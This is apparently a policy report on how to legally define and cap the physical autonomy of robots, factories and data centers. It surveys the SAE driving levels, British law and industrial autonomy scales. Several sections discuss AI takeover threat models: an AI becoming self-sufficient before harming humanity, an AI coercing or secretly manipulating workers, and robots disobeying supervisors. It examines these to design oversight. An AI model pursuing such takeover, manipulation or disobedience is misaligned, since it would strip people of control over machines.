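# Defining levels of physical autonomy for legal restrictions on robots and automated facilities

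## What physical autonomy means and why a law would measure it

Physical autonomy is how far a machine or facility can do its physical work without people. Delivery robots, driverless taxis, automated factories and data centers all have some of it. Some people who worry about losing control of advanced AI want the law to cap physical autonomy. They are concerned about factories, data centers and robot fleets that could keep running and growing after people stopped helping. A cap needs a definition that a regulator can measure and that a company cannot easily evade. The everyday word "autonomous" is not precise enough, because it covers several properties that a machine or facility can have separately.

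A driverless truck that needs a mechanic every week can steer, brake and change lanes with an empty cab, and it may go for days without anyone touching it. If the mechanic quits, the truck will stop running within a week or two. A factory whose machines can find a worn bearing, make and fit a new one, and build more machines of the same kind could carry on if everyone left, even if managers had been choosing each morning what it made. The truck looks more autonomous to someone watching traffic, but the factory looks more autonomous to someone worried about machines that no longer need people.

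### Deciding, running unattended, and existing without human labor

The truck on the highway makes decisions without a person, but that says little about who does the physical work, since a computer can also make the decisions in a building full of people. A reader of Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, said roughly this about Amazon's fulfillment centers, where workers take items off shelves and pack them at a machine's direction. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, discuss a much more extreme case in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee grants that an AI model might in theory make all of a society's high-level decisions while people with cameras and earpieces did exactly what it told them, though he doubts that people would put up with it. Such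 a system would still need people for physical tasks as simple as replacing a fuse.

A machine or facility runs without a person present when nobody is on site, even if someone controls it from elsewhere. A truck steered by a remote driver over a video link has nobody aboard, but a person makes every decision. The natural measure of running without a person present is unattended running time, which is how long inspectors observe a facility running with nobody in it. This is easy to record but can be misread, because a building can stand empty for a month just because the next service visit is a month away.

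In this report, self-sufficiency means a system's ability to maintain, supply and reproduce itself with no human labor. The truck has almost none, and the same is true of the humanoid robot in one of Lee's examples, which works for a week until a motor in its elbow wears out and its owner has to send it back to the factory. The measure of self-sufficiency is survival time, which is how long a facility could run after all human labor, on site and remote, and all deliveries that need people had stopped.

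The distinction matters for drafting because a rule that restricts one of these properties can leave the others unchanged. Suppose a statute required a manager to approve every production run at the self-repairing factory. A person would then make the decisions, but the factory would be just as able to survive without people as before. If the approval step failed or someone bypassed it, nothing physical would stop the machines.

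### Why the safety argument turns on self-sufficiency

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines "loss of control" as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. That definition does not mention robots or factories. Cotra linked loss of control to them in a January 2026 post for the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*. She wanted a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term for AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, which she thinks has become too vague to argue about usefully. She proposed a completely self-sufficient AI population: a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, industrial plant and robots, that could keep making copies of itself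 indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The definition covers several kinds of work that differ greatly in difficulty. To keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power plants, chips and buildings, presumably by operating large numbers of robots. To multiply, they might at first shrink their own software so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power sources. To keep growing for very long, they would also need substitutes for whatever ran short and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. A lawmaker need not adopt the whole definition, because even a facility that could do only the upkeep would keep running if people stopped coming to work.

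Cotra argues that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, because otherwise they would not survive either. This argument applies only to AIs that act to preserve themselves, since an AI indifferent to its own survival would have no such reason to wait.

Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) partly fills that gap, from a more skeptical starting point. In it, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes how he and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, but that engineered pathogens or a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases might not, though both routes would be immensely hard. They also listed four things an AI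 would need: the objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. The last is necessary because extinction would take follow-up work after society had begun to collapse. Even an AI with no interest in its own future would therefore have to operate without human support for long enough to cause extinction. This is a weaker condition than Cotra's, which requires indefinite growth.

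Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse chemicals, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research. He does not conclude that governments should restrict automation, but if he is right that all four conditions are necessary, keeping machines dependent on people would block one of them.

A legal threshold set at self-sufficiency would not block a takeover. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could seize control of the world, and hold it securely, while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They might also manipulate or coerce people into building what they lacked, perhaps in secret. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI that had already taken control could spend as long as it liked on the rest of its plan. On this view the threshold comes too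 late, and Cotra says nobody should wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting control measures in place.

A legal line could serve a more modest purpose by keeping machines dependent on people, who could then stop them by withholding work if enough of them were free to refuse. Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people that would take, and Cotra worries that once machines need only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough to keep them running. A line would also give inspectors something to look for. Cotra argues that an AI trying to take over in the near future would be taking steps toward greater self-sufficiency, which people could watch for. The line would also come well before the condition Cotra describes in another post, in which every country relies wholly on an automated military, people are worse than useless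 in any physical contest, and AI systems could trivially take over. She places that condition well past the first barely self-sufficient AI.

Cotra's definition depends on what people have built and deployed as well as on what AI could do in principle. This makes it more useful to a legislator than to a forecaster, because a government can license and inspect deployment. A model might be capable of running the entire industrial stack, but if people still build and maintain the power plants, the AI population is not self-sufficient (although Cotra allows that the AIs might find some creative way around the gap). But Cotra expects AI companies, chip plants and their equipment suppliers to race to automate once the capability exists, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Part of her reason is that the industry is lightly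 regulated, which such a law would change. The law would have to be in force before the race started, and it would be working against a strong profit motive from the start.

How urgent that is depends on whose forecast one believes. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. In the intervening decades, he expects specialized machines to take over 95 to 99% of a job while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot, repairing it when it breaks, or unloading the self-driving truck. If he is right, many facilities will spend years just short of self-sufficiency. Cotra also foresees an ambiguous period in which people do odd tasks throughout the AI industry and nobody is sure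 how replaceable they are. A definition that sorts only the extreme cases would be of little use during those years, when a regulator would most need it.

### Lee's argument and the proposal to keep it true

Lee's essay on why he does not fear an AI takeover relies heavily on AI's need for people. In passages quoted back to him by readers of Understanding AI, he argues that nobody can control the world without "manpower, infrastructure, natural resources", and that a rogue AI would start out controlling none of these. He points out that few if any robots have the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or underground fiber-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. In the comments, he adds that an AI with a trillion dollars could not quietly build factories for killer robots. It would need permits, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and the workers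 would realize what they were making and report it. He proposes keeping AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure. In a later essay, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he again argues that a rogue AI would begin at a massive material disadvantage to governments and large corporations, which would not want to give up their power.

This argument is reasonable for now, but the part about robots will not hold indefinitely. One of Lee's readers wrote that the shortage of dexterous robots was "all due to change soon", and that perhaps governments should consider banning humanoid robots and other machines able to do the physical jobs that only people can do now: "Let's just make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". The reader was willing to justify the ban on labor-market grounds alone, and thought human-scale robots would be easier to regulate than software.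 Under the proposal, large, clumsy machines would stay legal, including military ones.

A second reader proposed a cheaper rule: only an operator on site could control repair robots, never anyone over the internet, and one operator could run up to ten of them. The reply, apparently from the first reader, was that a rule has to hold worldwide against people with strong reasons to break it, and that inspectors can see whether a robot has human-level dexterity more easily than they can detect a wireless connection. The same reader conceded that the ban would have a huge economic cost. Another reader objected to the cost of Lee's own proposal and wanted to try alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) first, turning to the proposal only if alignment failed.

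The operator rule puts a person back in charge of decisions but doesn't limit what the robots can do, so a fleet might be physically able to maintain itself without its operators. The dexterity ban tries to keep human manual work indispensable but doesn't regulate who makes decisions. Neither rule fully answers the reader who gave the fulfillment-center example, who added that an AI in charge of such a center could ship anything anywhere without the workers knowing. Those workers are indispensable, but that gives them no control over what they are helping to do. Researchers at RAND have since treated the combination of AGI with highly mobile, dexterous robots as a national security risk, while judging that the benefits of advanced robots probably outweigh the risks in many contexts.

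### What a legal definition has to contain

To turn these ideas into law, a drafter has to decide what the rule classifies, what quantity an inspector measures, what threshold triggers the legal consequence, and what test produces the measurement. The ideas were never meant as statutory text, and each leaves much of this open.

| Idea | Object | Quantity | Threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
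| Cotra's self-sufficient AI population | All AI systems plus the industry behind them | Ability to keep making copies with no human labor | Indefinitely | Every human dies (a thought experiment) |
| Vermeer's fourth condition | An AI and whatever supports it | Ability to carry on without people | Long enough to finish causing extinction | None given |
| Ban on dexterous robots | A robot | Dexterity | Human level | Inspection, with no method given |
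| On-site operator rule | An operator and the robots under that operator's control | Robots per operator, and where control comes from | Ten robots, no internet control | A check for wireless links, which is hard to do |

Cotra's definition works as a forecasting target, but no inspector can run the test it describes. In her conversation with Lee, she says one or more weaker milestones will probably be more directly relevant to policy, such as ones based on how many people a given population of AIs needs and whether those people must be experts.

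A more usable rule might say that every large automated facility must be a human-dependent facility, meaning one that would stop within a stated time, say 30 days, if people withdrew their labor. The quantity (survival time) and the threshold (30 days) seem clear, but the result depends on which object is measured. A truck that needs a mechanic every week complies easily if it is measured alone. If the depot is measured instead, and it has repair robots and a year's stock of spare parts, the same truck may belong to a facility that breaks the rule. The self-copying factory might comply because it draws its electricity from a grid that people maintain, and would stop at the first long power cut.

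That last result could reverse without any change to the factory. If the power company automated its own maintenance, the factory's survival time would jump, because survival time counts only the loss of deliveries that need people. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, raised the underlying problem when she said she found it hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. A law has to make that separation somewhere or classify whole supply chains.

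Choosing a test is also difficult. An inspector can count the people in a building, but it is harder to establish what would happen if they and all their remote colleagues stopped work. That requires either trusting the company's documents or sending the people away and watching.

No law yet seems to restrict a facility for being self-sufficient, and the reader who proposed banning dexterous robots presented the ban as an idea policymakers had yet to take up. Anyone drafting such a law today would have to borrow from definitions of autonomy that engineers and legislators wrote for other purposes, such as road safety.

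## The SAE driving levels and their use in law

The most widely used scale of machine autonomy sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 for a car that a person drives to 5 for a car that can drive itself anywhere. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and truck industries, publishes it as standard J3016. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that other standards and even government regulations refer to it, often inaccurately. A law restricting physical autonomy could not adopt the whole scale, because the levels only track who drives. Some of SAE's choices would also work in a law about factories or robots, but others would cause problems there.

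SAE first published J3016 in January 2014. Two other scales already existed, as the social researchers Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe recount in an essay for Technology and Society. The US road safety regulator had drawn up five levels in 2013, and a group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had written its own set. SAE's committee largely adopted the German levels and added a sixth, for a car with no limits on where it can drive. SAE wrote the current edition, dated April 2021, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The main changes were a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

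### Splitting up the driving

The previous edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) divides a driver's effort into strategic, tactical and operational. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort is maneuvering in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding to overtake, and operational effort is the split-second work of steering and braking. The levels cover only the tactical and operational parts, which together make up the "dynamic driving task". A taxi would therefore not get a higher level for choosing its own destinations instead of receiving them from a dispatcher.

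The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), lists six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to what is there, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others. SAE treats monitoring and response as a pair, which for a cyclist ahead means noticing the cyclist, recognizing what it is, preparing to react, and reacting. A system can steer and brake smoothly and still be bad at this, so the scale considers it separately. The system must also perform its part of the driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, and conventional cruise control doesn't respond to other traffic, so a car with only those two features is level 0.

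Fallback is the response when something breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle. A person can take over the driving, or either the person or the system can bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", SAE's term for a stable stop, such as parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. SAE treats fallback as a separate ability because a system that drives well for hours may still be unable to cope with its own failure.

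SAE calls those conditions the operational design domain. They can include place, weather, time of day, speed and type of road. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts during the day along a fixed route from a seaport to a distribution center 30 miles away.

The level follows from who does each of these things:

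| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring and response | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, person does the other | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
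| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At level 2 the person is still driving, because the system may miss things and the person has to catch them. At level 3 the person can stop watching the road but has to stay ready to take over. "Unlimited" at level 5 means anywhere that a typically skilled person could drive, so a car that waits out a white-out snowstorm still qualifies. A car that could drive anywhere in the United States but stays out of Canada for legal reasons also qualifies, because the restriction isn't technological.

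### One highway car at two levels

Suppose a carmaker sells a feature that drives on highways. The owner drives to the on-ramp, switches the feature on and reads a book. Shortly before the exit, the car asks the owner to take over. Since the feature steers, brakes, monitors and responds, it is at level 3 or above. The exact level depends on what the carmaker designed the car to do if the owner doesn't take over.

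If the design relies on the owner to take over on request, the feature is at level 3. SAE International calls this owner a "fallback-ready user", who must be able to drive and must respond to the request. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after making it. The owner must also react to obvious breakdowns, such as a tire blowout, even without an alert. If the car can always bring itself to a safe stop when nobody responds, the feature is at level 4, and the owner is a passenger until the highway ends.

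The two cars behave identically on every trip where the owner answers promptly, so an inspector could ride in one for a month of such trips without learning which it was.

A car that can pull over only when there is a clear shoulder stays at level 3, because a level 4 car must always be able to perform the fallback itself. SAE International rules out calling the first car a "partial" level 4 or giving it a fractional level. Some level 3 cars will stop in their own lane if the owner fails to respond, but SAE classes that as a "failure mitigation strategy" rather than a fallback, so it doesn't raise the level either.

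Asking what happens when the expected person doesn't turn up would also be useful in a factory. Two plants might both call a technician whenever a machine jams, and their records might be identical for years because the technician always comes. If the technician stopped coming, one plant might halt within the hour while the other cleared its own jams.

### What a regulator can infer from a level

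An SAE level applies to a driving feature while that feature is engaged. One car might have adaptive cruise control at level 1, highway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and automated valet parking at level 4, and be at level 0 when they are all off. SAE International therefore advises against calling a vehicle "automated" or "autonomous". The exception is a vehicle that only ever drives itself, because the feature's level is then also the vehicle's. A law on physical autonomy would have to specify whether a machine's unused modes count. A rule based only on the mode in use might not restrict a warehouse that can run without staff but has people on every shift.

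The manufacturer sets the level. SAE says levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify one. The level depends on the role the designer gave the person, even if the person ignores it. A level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, and a level 5 feature does not drop to level 4 just because it meets a road it can't handle. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, treats the level and the operational design domain together as a promise to the public about what a feature can do.

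Stayton and Stilgoe argue that a test car aiming for level 4 can be no higher than level 3 in practice if it needs a backup driver to stay safe. SAE disagrees, and in its 2018 edition calls it incorrect to downgrade a level 4 design because a test driver has to supervise it. SAE's approach keeps the vocabulary stable while a company develops a product, but Stayton and Stilgoe's is better for a regulator trying to find out how much a machine depends on people today.

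The numbers also do not measure ability. SAE describes them as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements and do not rank them by merit or technical sophistication. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, because physical barriers keep everything else away. A level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has a much harder job. A level 4 shuttle confined to one street may also be less capable than a level 2 car that steers itself through ordinary traffic under supervision. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the low-speed pods on separate tracks at Heathrow Airport are both at level 4, but Stayton and Stilgoe say they have little in common. In Koopman's more extreme example, level 4 could legitimately include both a car that pulls over every kilometer and waits for a driver to get it moving again,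 and a robotaxi that never fails inside its area.

A level 4 taxi that stops at unexpected roadworks can send a request to a remote worker, who draws a new path for it. SAE International calls this remote assistance, because the car still does all the driving. The taxi stays at level 4 whether it needs such help once a year or every ten minutes, because the levels do not take into account how often people intervene. Remote driving, in which the remote worker steers and brakes, is not driving automation.

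### How legislators have used the scale or worked around it

SAE International calls the levels in its J3016 standard "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". The standard is voluntary and sets no performance requirements, so an unsafe car does not violate it merely by being unsafe. Words such as "driver" and "operate" may also have different meanings in a statute. Using the levels in law is still consistent with SAE's stated purposes, one of which is to answer questions of scope for people writing laws and regulations.

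SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" entirely. It explains that the word was used in robotics for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but gradually broadened until it meant little more than "automated". In the older sense, a car that relies on outside communication for important functions is "cooperative" rather than autonomous. The same objection applies to a factory that its owner calls autonomous while an outside firm monitors it around the clock.

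SAE noted in 2018 that some American states had defined "autonomous" in legislation to correspond roughly to level 3 and above. A line there separates cars whose drivers must monitor the road from cars whose drivers need not, which makes sense for traffic law because someone has to be responsible for noticing a cyclist. But a company can stay below the line by telling a person to keep watching, however seldom that person has to do anything. Such a line would work badly in a law on physical autonomy, because an automated plant could escape the law by paying one employee to look at a screen.

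The United Kingdom has tried two approaches that do not depend on a level number. Under a 2018 act, the transport minister could decide which vehicles to list as automated. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers writing for DAC Beachcroft, report that the list was still empty in June 2026. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, replaced the minister's open discretion with a test. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply the act, sets out the test's two parts. The vehicle must have been designed or adapted to travel autonomously using one of its features, and it must be able to do so safely and legally.

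The first part resembles SAE's approach, since it considers a feature and what its designer intended it to do. The second part adds a requirement that J3016 lacks, which is that the government must satisfy itself that the vehicle can actually do the job before authorizing it. The vehicle must first receive type approval, which checks that it meets technical standards, and regulators continue to monitor it after authorization. The minister must also assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year.

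The British scheme uses its own term, "user-in-charge", for a person to whom the vehicle can hand back control. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose four-year review led to the act, also recommended a licensing regime for vehicles with no user-in-charge. These legal roles carry duties, and a feature's SAE level does not show who holds them.

Defining "safely" has been the hard part. Under the act, the government must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport found that people agreed with this phrase more readily than they could define it. Its draft turns the phrase into behaviors that an examiner can test, such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. One draft principle covers staying within the geographical and technical limits of the authorization, which gives legal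 force to something like the operational design domain.

Much of this is not yet in operation. The act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation on ten draft principles ran until 9 September 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that the first parts to take effect provide the legal basis for self-driving taxi and bus services. The government also asked for evidence on how authorization, data collection and enforcement should work, but had not published its response by August 2026. The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to a ministerial letter summarized in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). A United Nations regulation on automated driving should come into force earlier that year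 if countries adopt it.

The British test requires both intention and capability. A company that passes can put its vehicle on the road, so it wants to prove both. Under a cap on physical autonomy, a company would want to fail the test, and a firm whose factory could run for a year without people could avoid the cap by saying that it never intended the factory to do so. A restriction based on the test would therefore have to apply when either part was true, or leave intention out.

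### Criticisms of the levels

J3016 is not a safety standard and does not claim to be one, but Koopman's main complaint is that a car that met only its minimum requirements for level 2 or 3 would probably be unsafe. People supervise automation badly, and they get worse as it improves because they have less to do, yet SAE leaves driver monitoring optional at level 2. At level 3, owners are told not to watch the road, even though some failures need an instant reaction. Koopman has seen people drive on with smoke pouring from the engine or a completely flat tire, so he doubts that someone absorbed in a film will notice an "evident" failure. Even an owner who feels a wheel come off in fast rush-hour traffic will probably hit another car before getting control.

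SAE can assign a person the job of fallback, but that does not make the person able to do it. This weakness matters for any law that relies on a human role. For example, a statute might require ten maintenance workers at an automated plant, but after five years without a serious fault, there may be no one among them who remembers how to restart it.

Koopman (2021) also finds the SAE scale unsuitable for explaining cars to the public. In *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, he proposes sorting vehicles by who is responsible for driving, for driving safety and for other safety matters, with categories that a person could grasp from a single picture. A regulator might like this approach for a different reason, because a duty is easier to enforce against a named person or company than against a level.

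Stayton and Stilgoe object to the numbered levels themselves, because a scale from 0 to 5 suggests that automation advances in a straight line, that more is better, and that level 5 is the goal. Engineers have found that level 3 might be harder to achieve than level 4, despite its lower number, because handing control back to a distracted person is difficult. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, announced in 2017 that fully self-driving cars were here, and a year later doubted that anyone would ever reach level 5. Stayton and Stilgoe call level 5 utopian, since every real system works within constraints.

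Stayton and Stilgoe also think the scale obscures how much a system depends on its surroundings. London's Docklands Light Railway has run with simple automation and no drivers on board since it opened in 1987, because the railway tightly controls what can get onto the track. They want descriptions of automated vehicles to start with conditions such as roads, digital connections and the behavior of other road users. J3016 leaves all of these to the operational design domain, which a company can describe in as much or as little detail as it likes. This seems to be the most important criticism for a law on self-sufficiency, because a machine that looks independent may rely on people elsewhere to keep its environment simple, and would stop without them.

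J3016 can be defended as a vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes the effort as establishing a "nomenclature standard". J3016 gave engineers a shared meaning for terms such as "fallback". SAE also warns against several of the mistakes that critics describe, such as labeling a whole vehicle or treating the levels as a ranking. This is a fair defense of the document but a weaker one of the numbers, because readers will keep taking 4 to be more than 3 despite the warnings. The defense also gives legislators no reason to use the levels as a threshold, since a good vocabulary does not have to measure anything.

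### The work outside the driving task

SAE International uses the term "fleet operations" for the jobs that support a driverless fleet, including preparing vehicles for service, dispatching them, dealing with breakdowns, and repair and maintenance. These jobs are not part of the dynamic driving task, so they do not affect a vehicle's level. Charging and cleaning presumably count as preparing vehicles for service, and the scale does not cover manufacturing. A level 5 car, which SAE labels "full driving automation", could still need a person to plug it in, wipe its sensors, change its tires and build its replacement.

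Fallback has the same limit. In one of SAE's examples, a level 4 taxi that breaks down turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons emergency assistance. This is a complete success on the SAE scale, because the car has stopped safely without a driver. But whether the fleet could survive without people depends on what happens next. If nobody comes, the taxi stays on the shoulder, and the fleet shrinks by one car with each such failure.

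A drafter could keep SAE's method but apply it to upkeep instead of driving. The levels would depend on who charges the machine, who cleans it, who finds and repairs its faults and who makes its parts, and on what happens if those people stop coming. They would vary independently of the driving level. For example, a taxi company with level 4 cars might start with human mechanics and later buy robots that could change tires, clean cabins and rebuild motors. Its fleet would then depend far less on people, though the cars would still be at level 4.

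## Autonomy scales for robots, factories, process plants and networks

Engineers were grading automation long before SAE defined its levels for cars, and other industries have since written scales for robots, process plants, telecom networks, trains and ships. Some of these would suit a law on physical autonomy better than the driving levels do, because they apply to whole facilities or account for whether anyone is on site. But they mostly grade normal operation, so a factory can get a high grade while people still do all its repairs.

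### Ten levels and four functions

Many later scales descend from a list of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report covers how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of that work a computer could take over. Nobody at the time could build a robot that would do unfamiliar jobs on the seabed alone, so the practical plan was to have a computer do short stretches of work while a person supervised. In one experimental system from those years, an operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If the nut did not come off, the arm turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by grabbing the controls.

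The ten levels describe who makes a decision. At level 1 a person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up, the computer acts without asking. It always reports afterward at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

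The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a law concerned with what happens when people leave. If all the operators walked out, a level 5 machine would stop at its next decision, while a level 6 machine would go ahead unless someone objected. An inspector could check this in an afternoon by asking the operators not to respond. This would show whether the machine needed human decisions, but not whether it needed people for physical work.

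A single number also doesn't show which part of a job the computer does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying out the action. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the levels can differ within one system. A fulfillment center run by software is hard to place on the ten-level scale, because nobody vetoes the software's decisions but people do the physical work. With a separate score for each function, the center is highly automatic at handling information and making decisions, and manual at carrying them out.

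Parasuraman and colleagues wrote their model to help designers decide what to automate. They judge a design mainly by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and they also consider reliability and the consequences of mistakes. They point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it, and can give operators new things to coordinate. A plant that automates its valves might therefore employ as many people as before in different jobs, so a regulator can't measure dependence just by listing what a company has automated.

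Carrying out an action is the function closest to physical work, but it covers only the action the system is built to perform. A controller that opens a valve by itself counts as fully automatic for this function, even if a fitter has to replace the valve every year.

### What counts as a robot

A law that restricts robots has to define "robot". *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning" and autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". ISO still listed this edition as current in June 2026. The draft of the next edition, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps both definitions word for word. ISO members had until May 1, 2026, to vote on it.

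The definition covers only a robot's "intended tasks." A robot that welds all day without help has autonomy in this sense even if a mechanic changes its worn cables, because nobody intended the robot to change them itself. ISO adds that the quality of a robot's decisions and its independence from people can show its degree of autonomy. The only metrics it cites for this are for medical equipment, so a drafter who borrowed the definition would still need a scale.

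ISO's vocabulary classifies a remotely steered arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. That category also includes unpowered exoskeletons. A cap on robots that used ISO's terms would not apply to a warehouse full of arms that people steered from another country. That exemption might be right, since the arms would stop if the people did, but it would last only until the owner installed software that could steer them. The draft edition notes that a mobile robot can have a remote control in addition to working autonomously, so a machine that can do both is still a robot.

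The draft edition also defines an "autonomous mode", in which a robot accomplishes its mission without direct human intervention. ISO's example is a service robot waiting for a command. A company that reported its robots' hours in autonomous mode could presumably include idle hours, so the figure would be a poor measure of how much work the robots did without people.

A machine's intelligence is also a bad guide to how long it can run without people. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the driving levels to robots and software agents. Level 0 includes a factory arm that repeats a fixed sequence without sensing anything and carries on even if a part is missing. Level 2 includes a robot vacuum that maps and cleans a room but needs a person to help it avoid new obstacles or resume after a pause. A line of level 0 arms could still run unattended all weekend if parts kept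 arriving in the right place, while the vacuum might get stuck within an hour.

The higher levels differ partly in what the robot is permitted to do. Mirsky's example for level 4 is a warehouse robot that works inside a fence and that supervisors can override, whereas a level 5 system needs no human oversight under any conditions. The same robot might qualify for either level depending on whether it had to obey its supervisors. Mirsky wants some machines to be able to disobey for good reasons, and suggests that the warehouse robot might break through the fence to move explosives away from a fire. A regulator who relies on a fence should check whether it is strong enough to hold the robot.

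### ABB's levels for industry

ABB, which makes industrial automation equipment, has a scale that covers factories and process plants as well as vehicles. Gamer and Isaksson, two ABB researchers, proposed it in 2018 in what they called an opinion piece and a work in progress. They distinguish autonomy from ordinary automation by the kind of event a system can handle. A conventional controller reduces the current when it senses that a motor is running too fast, while an autonomous system has to deal with events its programmers did not necessarily anticipate, such as an unfamiliar obstacle in the road. The levels depend mainly on the scope of the automated task and the role of the human.

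| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People are in charge, perhaps with a lot of low-level automation | A motor with a speed controller |
| 1 | The system advises or informs people | Software that locates vehicles in a mine |
| 2 | The system takes control for limited periods when a person asks, and people monitor it | A ship's autopilot on a set route |
| 3 | The system takes control in certain situations and monitors its surroundings; people confirm its solutions or act as a fallback | Drilling holes in a mine and loading them with explosives |
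| 4 | The system has full control in certain situations and learns from its past actions | A ship that docks itself |
| 5 | The system has full control in all situations, and people may be absent | An electric vehicle that loads ore (an aspiration in 2018) |

Gamer and Isaksson put the main dividing line between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2 a person is essentially in active control, and from level 3 has a passive role at most. This looks like a natural place for a legal threshold, although level 3 includes two very different arrangements. A plant where people have to confirm each solution will halt soon after they leave, while one where they are only a fallback may run until the first emergency. Sheridan and Verplank's scale separates these arrangements as levels 5 and 6, but ABB's levels do not.

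Another problem is that level 4 requires the system to learn from its past actions. This requirement suits a company planning its products but not a law on self-sufficiency, because a plant with fixed software might need fewer people than one that learns. Even level 5, like SAE's level 5, covers only operating the machine, not maintaining it.

The levels spread quickly. *Autonomous systems*, a follow-up by Isaksson and Gamer about five years later, reports that the Industry 4.0 community published them in 2019. The publisher was Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German network of companies and public bodies that promotes digital manufacturing. A longer version of ABB's work, whose title names process engineering, operations and maintenance, appeared in a journal in 2020. Those subjects are closer to what a law on self-sufficiency should cover, but the levels still depend on the scope of the task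 and the role of the human.

Isaksson and Gamer were surprised by how soon process companies took an interest. By 2020 the Norwegian energy company Equinor had announced plans for an unmanned oil and gas platform in the North Sea. ABB also automated the start-up of Equinor's Aasta Hansteen gas field, 300 kilometers from land, so that an operator could do it with one button, saving about 5,000 clicks and up to ten hours. A scale like ABB's is suited to recording this shift of control from people to software. But the automation didn't change who does physical repairs, such as replacing a leaking seal, and that matters a great deal on a platform so far from land.

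ABB has also trained AI on the past actions of plant operators. In 2023 it began research meant to let several AI agents control large sections of a plant, or all of it. If the research succeeds, a company could remove all its control room operators while keeping all its maintenance workers.

### Scoring several things at once

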